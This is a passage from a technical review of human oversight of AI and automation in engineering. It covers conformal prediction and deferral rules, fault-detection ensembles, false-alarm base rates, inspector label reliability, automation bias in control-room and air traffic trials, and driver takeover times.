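With 99 measurements and a miss rate of 5 percent, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 95. This holds for any model, but a poor model will have wide intervals.

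It assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. A pump that has aged since calibration violates this assumption. Repeated predictions for the same case can also violate it. *PHDME* (2026), which predicts how physical systems evolve, pools the errors of several random predictions for each calibration case. Predictions for one case tend to have similar errors, so ten predictions for each of 100 cases provide less information than one prediction for each of 1,000 cases.

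The guarantee is also an average over all cases, as *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) states. If 5 percent of pumps run hot, the intervals can miss the true value for every hot pump and still meet a 95 percent guarantee, as long as they miss no others. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases that the model keeps after deferral. Very low miss rates require many calibration measurements, because the list must be long enough to include position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. A miss rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 measurements.

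For classification, the method returns a set of possible labels instead of an interval, and the model can defer to a person when the set contains more than one label. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) proposes a more gradual rule for defects on silicon wafers. The software gives one diagnosis if it is sufficiently reliable, gives two if the doubt is between two plausible patterns, and otherwise refers the wafer to a person.

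### Deferring when an equation does not balance

The software can also put the prediction into an equation and defer the case to a person if the residual exceeds a limit. At the leaking pipe junction, for instance, the missing 1 kg/s would trigger deferral, as long as the check comes before any projection layer.

*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the residual as the score in conformal prediction. Calibration then needs no measured answers, because an exact solution has a residual of zero. But the guarantee covers only the size of the residual, not the error in the prediction. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* keeps the measured answers and uses the residual $R(x)$ to widen the interval around the prediction $f(x)$:

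$$f(x)\pm q\left(1+\lambda|R(x)|\right)$$

With $q=1$ °C and $\lambda=2$, the interval is ±1 °C where the equation holds exactly and ±4 °C where the residual is 1.5. An operator could refer every case with an interval wider than ±3 °C. The average guarantee holds for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, but this rule picks out the wrong predictions only if errors tend to be large where residuals are large. It does not refer a wrong prediction that satisfies the equation exactly, such as one that swaps two outlet flows.

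### Confident errors on unfamiliar faults

A rule that sends uncertain predictions to a person cannot catch a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of printing defects on electric shavers, warns that a model trained on few samples may label a new defect as a known type with high confidence. The manufacturer then has to trust every prediction or add manual checks.

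Jalayer and colleagues measured how often this happens with bearings. Their data came from a motor test rig with one healthy condition and five faults. They left one of the six conditions out of training at a time and counted how often each method flagged it. They set the entropy threshold from familiar cases, at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

| Method | Unseen condition flagged, average | Range over the six tests | Familiar cases flagged, average |
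|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 71.4% | 41–89% | 9.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 41–98% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble of four identical designs | 93.9% | 77–99% | 14.6% |
| Ensemble of two different designs | 97.5% | 93–100% | 10.3% |

The ensembles did much better, but the variation in the results matters as much as the average. When the unseen condition was a damaged ball, the Bayesian network flagged only 47 percent of the cases and gave the rest a known label with no warning. All the methods were also weaker at flagging slight sensor noise. The best ensemble flagged 48 to 59 percent of these cases, although a missed flag does harm only if the noise also changes the diagnosis.

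Jalayer and colleagues' second threshold cut the best ensemble's false flags to 1.8 percent while still flagging 89.1 percent of the unseen cases. However, they chose this threshold using examples of the supposedly unseen condition, which a real plant would not have. The rates for familiar cases are probably too low as well. Each example contains 512 readings and starts 200 readings after the one before, so neighbouring examples share 312 readings. They then split the examples at random, so the training data contained parts of many test cases.

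### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose that one case in 10,000 has a fault, and that a detector catches 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy cases. A million cases contain 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 cases are healthy and cause 9,999 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.99}{0.0001\times0.99+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.0098$$

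or about 1 percent. Catching every fault would hardly change this figure, but reducing the false-alarm rate changes it a lot:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

A detector can still be worth having if only 1 percent of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, finding one fault takes about five hours, which is worthwhile if the fault is a cracked turbine disc. It is too long to spend finding a scratched casing, and people may stop taking the alarms seriously. Jalayer and colleagues' best ensemble would do worse at this fault rate. It flags 10.3 percent of familiar cases, so fewer than one in a thousand of its flags would be a new fault.

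A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it performs as well as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, 98 faults and 100 false alarms remain, so about half the alarms are real. The gain disappears if the errors share a cause, such as a loose sensor that distorts both tests.

### How far expert labels can be trusted

In Poole and colleagues' experiment, the labels were always right, because the researchers knew where they had put each mass. Labels from real inspections are less reliable. The best-known evidence comes from a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, which *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) reports in full. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven test bridges. In the routine inspections, they rated the deck, superstructure and substructure on the national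 scale from 0 to 9.

Phares, Washer and colleagues (2004), in *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, expect 95 percent of condition ratings to fall within two points of the average and only 68 percent within one point. Tang misquotes this result in a slide in *Multi-Modal Data Analytics for Predictive Human-AI Collaboration in Civil Infrastructure Systems*, citing it for the claim that 95 percent of condition ratings are questionable. The 95 percent figure describes how closely the ratings cluster, not how many are wrong.

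In the full report, FHWA found that inspectors gave each part of a bridge between four and five different ratings on average. Only one rating for each part can be right, so FHWA estimated that at least 48 percent of the ratings were wrong. Compared with the study's own reference ratings, 58 percent were wrong. Inspectors tended to rate parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high. A model trained on such labels would learn to understate serious deterioration.

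Averaging several inspectors' ratings would reduce the random scatter but not this shared tendency. Majority voting can make inspectors more likely to miss defects that are hard to see. In a close-up inspection of a steel bridge with seven weld cracks, the inspectors reported the cracks 3.9 percent of the time. At that rate, if ten inspectors looked at one crack independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 33 percent, but a majority vote would almost always label the weld as sound.

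Label errors also distort a model's measured performance. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of its system's apparent false alarms were subtle defects that human inspectors had missed. Label errors are harder to notice when the inspector and the model both miss a defect, because the test then counts the model's answer as correct.

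### When experts see only the hard cases

Active learning and deferral send experts the cases on which their answers are likely to vary most. In the FHWA study, ratings of parts in poor condition were among those that varied most. An expert's error rate on referred cases, $h$, may therefore be much higher than the same expert's rate on ordinary cases. Suppose a model keeps 90 percent of cases with a selective risk of 1 percent. The total error rate is 1.4 percent if the expert is wrong on 5 percent of the referred cases, but it rises to 3.9 percent, with most of the errors made by the expert, if the expert is wrong on 30 percent of them.

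Too many referrals may also make each review worse. In the FHWA study, inspectors who found weld cracks took longer than average and inspected fewer bridges a year. Those who reported no defects worked faster and inspected more. FHWA suggests that a heavy workload may have led to rushed inspections, but the evidence is only a correlation, and finding a crack itself slows an inspector down.

Referred cases are also an unrepresentative sample for retraining. In the false-alarm example, one case in 10,000 has a fault, but about one alarm in 100 does, so a model retrained only on the alarms would learn a fault rate about 100 times too high. If engineers know each case's chance of selection, they can correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. Under Poole and colleagues' rule, a reading with a 10 percent chance of inspection would count ten times as much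 as one that was certain to be inspected. Weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection.

For that reason, experts should also review a random sample of the cases that the model keeps. If they find no errors in 3,000 such cases, the selective risk is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided they would have recognised any error. But if the model makes one confident mistake in 10,000 kept cases, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26 percent chance of containing one.

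## Operators who decide on the model's advice

Deferral sends a person only the cases where the model's output is uncertain. If the person decides every case, with the model's output as advice, they also see the cases where it is wrong with high confidence. Whether this improves decisions depends as much on how the person responds to good advice as to bad.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose that a model errs at rate $e$, that the person corrects a share $d$ of its errors, and that the person wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its correct advice. The error rate of the two together is

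$$T=e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

The first term is the rate of model errors the person fails to correct, and the second is the rate of errors the person adds. With $e$ at 1 percent, $d$ at 50 percent and $f$ at 1 percent, the team errs in about 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the model alone. In 10,000 cases, the person corrects 50 of the model's 100 errors but changes 99 of its 9,900 correct answers to wrong ones.

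Review reduces the error rate only if $T<e$, which means

$$e>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

For a person with $d=50$ percent and $f=1$ percent, review helps only if the model is wrong in more than about 2 percent of cases.

| Model's error rate | Errors let through | Errors added | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 2.50% | 0.95% | 3.45% |
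| 20% | 10.00% | 0.80% | 10.80% |

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. If the model is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, an operator who corrects half of its errors improves overall accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct answers.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad. If each wrong override causes a needless shutdown and each uncorrected error does 100 times as much harm, the person in the 10,000 cases above causes 99 needless shutdowns and prevents harm equal to 5,000 such shutdowns.

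The shares $d$ and $f$ also vary with the situation. A person can correct an error only with evidence that the model lacked or misread, such as a reading from a second gauge or a report by phone from someone at the pump. An operator who sees the same sensor readings as the model, and has less time to study them, may have little to add.

### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

Automation bias lowers $d$. An operator may open a valve because the model recommends it, although a gauge shows that the tank is already over pressure (an error of commission). An operator may also overlook a rising temperature because the alarm list is empty (an error of omission).

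Rejecting good advice raises $f$. People reject it because it seems to contradict a written procedure, because the system was wrong last week, or because they would have solved the problem another way. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that badly designed output can make operators either trust the system too much or become too cautious.

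Telling people to be more sceptical does not solve the problem. If the model is wrong in 1 percent of cases and an operator rejects a tenth of its advice at random, then out of 1,000 recommendations the operator rejects, on average, one wrong one and 99 right ones. For review to help at this error rate, the share of wrong advice the operator rejects ($d$) has to be more than 99 times the share of right advice they reject ($f$), so the operator has to be very good at telling the two apart.

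### The average result in 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. This is consistent with the formula, since people who are worse at a task than the model will often be wrong when they overrule it.

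Few of the experiments concern engineering. Typical tasks were medical diagnosis, image recognition and spotting fake reviews, where each case is independent and does not change while the person decides. A control-room operator acts on a plant that keeps changing, so a correct decision made ten minutes late can be as bad as a wrong one. The comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone also matters less where the AI is not allowed to act alone. The gain of 0.64 is more relevant to an engineer deciding whether to give operators AI advice, though it too comes mostly from other fields.

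### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The closest thing to a control-room test is an experiment with a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them into four groups of 23. Each group had everything the previous one had, with one change:

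- The baseline group had procedures on paper and an alarm list that did not distinguish critical alarms from minor ones.
- The next group had alarms ranked by priority.
- Another group had ranked alarms and procedures on the screen instead of on paper.
- The last group also had advice from an AI system.

After about an hour of training, each participant faced three faults of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, automatic control of the nitrogen flow into the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow by hand to maintain pressure. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce a pump's power in the meantime. In the hardest, a temperature controller in the heat recovery section failed and many alarms went off. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating during the 18 minutes it took a field worker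 to repair the cooling system.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the AI's advice came from two models. The first, a probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations, checked for contradictory readings, such as a flow far below normal with the control set to automatic. It inferred the likely fault, compared the expected consequences of each possible action, and recommended the best one with a range for the setting. The second model, trained by reinforcement learning, then proposed an exact value. The screen showed this value only if it lay within the recommended range, so the AI included a physical check of its own. For the first fault, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen per hour and the exact value was 5.6. The operator made the final decision.

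#### Speed and failures

Amazu and colleagues analysed 87 of the participants. In the two easier scenarios, people with AI advice took their first control action much sooner than people with on-screen procedures alone. The averages were 107 seconds against 276 after the first fault began, and 63 against 267 after the second. People with AI advice also restored the pressure sooner and set off fewer alarms. In the second scenario they kept closer to the prescribed settings, and the consequences for the plant were less severe.

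Part of this gain comes from earlier warning rather than the quality of the advice. The AI detected the fault before the first alarm sounded, and times were measured from the start of the fault, so the AI group had a head start. An earlier alarm without advice might have achieved much of the same effect, but the experiment had no group to test that. The AI group also scored better on "overall performance", but in these two scenarios that score ranks people by how fast they cleared the alarm, so it is not separate evidence.

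Failure rates matter more for safety than speed does, and the AI made no statistically detectable difference to them in any of the three scenarios. Only ranking the alarms did. In the alarm flood, the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures failed significantly less often than the baseline group and kept the reactor under control for longer. Amazu and colleagues define "response time" in this scenario as survival time, so longer is better, although they discuss the increase as if it were a drawback.

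Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success using a logistic regression and a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on each other. The table gives the estimates for each form of support.

| Scenario | Statistical model | Paper procedures | Ranked alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
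| Tank pressure control | Logistic regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Nitrogen supply | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply | Logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood | Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the Bayesian network ranks the AI group third of four, while the logistic regression ranks it first. The difference probably arises because the regression has a single coefficient for the group. It therefore treats the four forms of support as steps on a scale and assumes that each step changes the odds by the same amount. Its steady rise from 31 to 45 percent comes partly from this assumption. The Bayesian network can give each group its own value, which makes its order more believable.

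Even so, the order of the groups is uncertain. The estimated success rates of 52 percent with ranked alarms and 31 percent with AI advice correspond to about 12 of 23 people and six or seven of 21, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The safest reading is that the AI sped up the response to simple faults but has not been shown to help in the flood.

#### Workload and awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants, some with AI advice and others with only on-screen procedures. People with the AI rated their task load lower on average, but the final consequences for the plant were about the same. During the alarm flood, however, people with the AI reported a higher load and their control settings became less accurate. The reinforcement-learning model kept changing its recommended temperature during the flood, and few people can keep up with such changes while alarms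 are going off. Advice that would work well if a machine carried it out may be too demanding for a person to follow.

Physical measurements give some support to the lower workload. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) studied 41 participants and found significantly smaller pupils in those with AI support, which usually indicates less mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Abbas and colleagues note that smaller pupils may also mean people were less engaged in the task.

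People with the AI also scored lower on a test of situation awareness, in which an observer asked them at three points what was happening and what would happen next. But the two groups did not take the same test. As Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observers asked people with the AI about its suggestions, starting as early as the second minute. They asked the others about alarms, usually from the sixth minute on, when those people had had more time to study the fault. The lower scores may reflect these differences as well as a real loss of understanding, which would make it harder to catch a wrong recommendation.

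#### What people did with the advice

Many participants who had the AI preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once. The AI's instructions were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant, so the two did not match line by line. Amazu and colleagues observed that people took the differences for contradictions, became confused and stopped using the AI.

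This rejection is unwarranted but understandable. When two sets of instructions appear to conflict, an operator who was thoroughly trained on only one has good reason to follow it. The remedy is to show operators which part of the procedure each piece of advice comes from and which steps it leaves out.

The participants made many mistakes unrelated to trust. Some did not notice the AI's suggestion, and others skipped steps in it. One person trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to.

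Trust ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. Abbas and colleagues describe a participant who followed the on-screen procedures instead of the AI and failed, yet rated the AI as more trustworthy than a participant who had followed its advice did. They suggest that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that the advice would have worked. Among the six people they examined closely, those with more industrial experience tended to prefer the procedures, but the sample is too small to generalise from.

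Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggestions in this experiment as the best available. The trial is therefore informative about $f$, because it shows what people lose when they ignore or mishandle good advice. It provides no estimate of $d$, because it did not test whether participants would catch deliberately wrong advice. Most participants were students in their first hours at an unfamiliar plant, and experienced operators might do better with or without the AI.

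### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have measured rejection more directly in air traffic control. Software can suggest how to turn or slow an aircraft to keep it away from another one, and the controller accepts the suggestion or does something else. An earlier European project, MUFASA, secretly based some of these suggestions on the controller's own previous solution to the same conflict. Controllers believed the suggestions came from a computer. They accepted the ones based on their own solutions more often and faster than others, but still rejected 25 percent of them, according to Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

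Westin and colleagues tried to find out why, with 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees. Each participant first solved the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic so that they would not recognise it. Two weeks later they met it again with advice on the screen. Some of the advice copied their own solution, and some copied a colleague's solution that was different but acceptable. The test examined three possible explanations:

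- *Inconsistency.* Ten of the 14 solved the conflict in the same way all four times by at least one definition of "the same way", such as always turning an aircraft to the right. All 14 did so at least three times out of four.
- *Prejudice against machines.* Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to a computer. In questionnaires, the controllers looked more favourably on advice from a person.
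- *Lack of understanding.* The nine trainees used either a simple display or one that showed more about the surrounding traffic. They thought the richer display made the advice easier to understand, but its effect in the simulation was small.

Inconsistency alone could account for a good part of the 25 percent. If a controller chooses the same solution three times out of four, a suggestion that copies an old choice will differ from the new one a quarter of the time. The sample is too small to rule out the other explanations. The comparison of human and computer advice uses data almost entirely from four people, because the researchers lost part of the fifth person's data.

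These rejections were probably harmless. A conflict between two aircraft usually has several safe solutions, and a controller who replaces one with another makes no error. The share $f$ in the formula should include only overrides that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The rejection rate may be close to $f$ in a chemical plant with one correct valve setting, but many times higher than $f$ in air traffic control.

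### Personalised advice

A later project, MAHALO, built advice around each controller's habits. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises its trials with 36 working controllers in two countries. The researchers recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and trained a machine learning system on the recordings. They then varied the source of the advice, which came from a model of the individual, a model of the group's average behaviour or an optimised model. They also varied how much the display revealed, from a line showing the proposed course to a diagram with a written explanation.

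Controllers responded better to a suggestion when it kept the aircraft as far apart as they themselves preferred, but not when it was based on the group's average. The amount of explanation had no effect overall, only in combination with the controller's preferences, because a clearer display made it easier to see whether the advice matched them. Cocchioni and colleagues point out that explanations can therefore reduce acceptance as well as increase it.

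They conclude that a system that does the right thing needs little explanation. But acceptance does not show that the advice was right. A model trained to copy a controller also copies that controller's mistakes, and the controller is unlikely to notice an error they would have made themselves. Personalisation can therefore lower both $f$ and $d$. For example, if it cuts $f$ from 5 to 1 percent and $d$ from 50 to 10 percent, the team's error rate falls from about 5.5 to 1.9 percent when the model errs in 1 percent of cases, but rises from 9.5 to 9.9 percent when the model errs in 10 percent of cases.

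Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that systems look for the best solution instead of purely imitating the controller. They want systems to adapt that solution to the controller's preferences where this doesn't reduce safety, and to explain any departure from those preferences. This would keep some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

### Several options instead of one answer

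The systems in the plant and in the air traffic trials recommended one action at a time. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, lets operators choose among several. It searches for ways to switch substation connections so that power flows around a line that would otherwise be overloaded.

When the model offers a list of options, the team can fail because the list contains no good option or because the operator picks a bad one. A power-flow calculation can test every option before anyone sees it, so the operator mainly contributes knowledge of what the calculation leaves out, such as a switch that has been unreliable or an approaching storm. Counting the overloads that the options would relieve measures the software's performance but not the value of the operator's review. To estimate $d$ and $f$, a grid operator would have to log the rejected options as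 well as the chosen one, then simulate what each rejected option would have done.

### Whether experts are less biased

Wrong advice can mislead professionals doing their own job as well as students in a laboratory. The clearest numbers come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

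Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists overcame, but even the most experienced were misled in many cases. For the most experienced, $d$ was about 46 percent and $f$ about 18 percent, so review lowers the error rate only if the model errs in more than about 28 percent of cases. Radiologists' categories are partly a matter of judgement, so some of the "errors" may be small disagreements, which are less likely over a pressure gauge reading.

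Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

By contrast, the air traffic controllers and the more experienced participants in the formaldehyde plant study tended to favour their own methods. Experts have firmer views, so they reject some bad advice but also some good advice. None of these studies supports assuming that risk is generally lower when the operators are experts. A safety case that relies on expert review needs values of $d$ and $f$ measured with its own operators, on advice that is sometimes wrong.

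### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have the weakest results. They had no overall effect on the controllers in MAHALO, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without. Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive, and Westin and colleagues warn that a well-designed one may conceal the automation's errors.

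Operators can check the advice against a display of the physical constraints. In the air traffic trials, a diagram around the selected aircraft marked every combination of speed and direction that would bring it too close to another aircraft. A controller can see at a glance whether a suggested course falls in a marked zone, without knowing how the software arrived at it.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested such a diagram with imperfect advice. Sixteen participants supervised an automated adviser in simulated traffic and had to find out when its advice rested on faulty data. An improved version of the diagram, which linked each zone to the aircraft that caused it, significantly helped them detect and diagnose the fault in a complex traffic situation. But it also encouraged them to take over from the automation when nothing was wrong. The display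 seems to have raised both $d$ and the number of overrides, so its net benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong and how good the participants' own solutions are.

The marked zones, like the limits a run-time monitor enforces, are only as accurate as the measurements they are based on, so the operator needs a second source of information to notice an error in those measurements.

Exposing operators to a decision aid's failures during training is meant to stop them from accepting its advice unchecked. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. Bahner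 and colleagues conclude that such training reduces the risk of insufficient checking but may not remove it.

Researchers disagree on when the advice should appear. After the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators form their own judgement first and see the AI's suggestion only if they ask for it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that advice arrive before the controller has decided. Late advice keeps the person's judgement independent, which should raise $d$, but people who have already made up their minds are more likely to reject good advice. Late advice would also have taken away most of the AI group's head start in the formaldehyde plant. Neither team compared early with late advice, so both recommendations are informed opinions.

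A different approach is to monitor the operator. Amazu and colleagues used a Bayesian network to predict from control-room logs which operators would fail. It was right in about 90 percent of cases but missed 22 percent of the failures. The number of alarms was the best predictor. However, they counted alarms over the whole scenario, including those that sounded after the situation was lost, so this result does not show that the method could warn in time.

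Abbas and colleagues used second-by-second data instead and report 95.8 percent accuracy in the alarm flood, with warnings well before the failures. Two mistakes in 48 runs would give that accuracy, and with so few runs the true error rate could still be above 10 percent. The researchers suggest that after a warning, the software could alert a supervisor or ask the operator for permission to take over the recovery. However, a false warning during an alarm flood would give the operator one more piece of advice to judge.

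## People who supervise automation and take over

A supervisor on the loop has to interrupt a system that is already acting. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The same steps apply in a control room, where the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose an action and carry it out, all while the system keeps acting.

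### How far a car travels during a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the driver takes three seconds to press the brake after the obstacle comes into view. The car covers 90 m in that time and another 75 m while braking at 6 m/s², for a total of 165 m. If the obstacle comes into view at 120 m, the car has only 30 m left when braking starts and hits the obstacle at about 23 m/s. A driver who took two seconds would hit it at about 13 m/s, and one who took 1.5 seconds would just stop in time.

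Some cars warn the driver when they reach the limit of what they can handle. The time budget is the time between that warning and when the driver must be in control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments that reported 520 average takeover times. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

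Much of this range in takeover times reflects what the experiments asked drivers to do. In one, drivers braked after 0.87 seconds on average when a bright red stop sign appeared. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds to take over, probably because they saw no need to hurry. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had taken over earlier in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

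The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because some drivers take far longer. The table is based on an assumed lognormal distribution of takeover times, with a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a long tail of slow responses.

| Time budget | Distance covered at 30 m/s | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m | 41% |
| 5 s | 150 m | 9% |
| 7 s | 210 m | 2% |
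| 10 s | 300 m | 0.3% |

Even with ten seconds' warning, about one driver in 370 takes over too late, and the car has to detect the problem 300 m ahead. Longer warnings stop helping at some point, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but say that this needs further study.

Most published takeover times stop at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so they leave out the time needed to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 210 m in those 7 seconds. The slowest driver took 21 seconds to regain control after reacting.

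Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis used driving simulators. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) lists several limits, including that participants know they are in an experiment and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. It also notes that collisions come from the outliers, which averages hide. Takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds, but the drivers may have been professionals who were watching the road.

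In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane. That was too late for a driver to respond, so drivers had to notice the problem themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes the human part of the job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when the process is behaving unusually, which takes more skill than normal running, but the computer now does the routine work that would have built that skill. Her examples came mostly from process plants.

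Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching the automation, a formerly experienced operator may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own control.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor in an emergency may have to act without this preparation.

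Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a level controller keeps opening the inlet valve further, and the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

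Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and later evidence supports some parts of it better than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact despite infrequent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

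### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch failures of an automatic monitor. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the software missed.

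*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report by the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design in detail for 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of them, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the constant software did much worse, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

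Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. Part of it may be a sensible division of attention, because participants had instructions to focus on tracking and fuel while also supervising the software. In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

Real supervisors see far fewer failures than these participants did. Even the better software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours fails 12,000 times less often, and the experiment cannot show how many of those rare failures a supervisor would catch.

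### Whether more automation makes failures worse

One possible pattern is that more automation improves performance while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). It rests largely on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published in 2014.

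For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by how much they automated and by how well people performed, counting only statistically significant differences. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance across 16 experiments (average correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after the automation failed in the nine experiments that measured it (average −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, although results differed between experiments.

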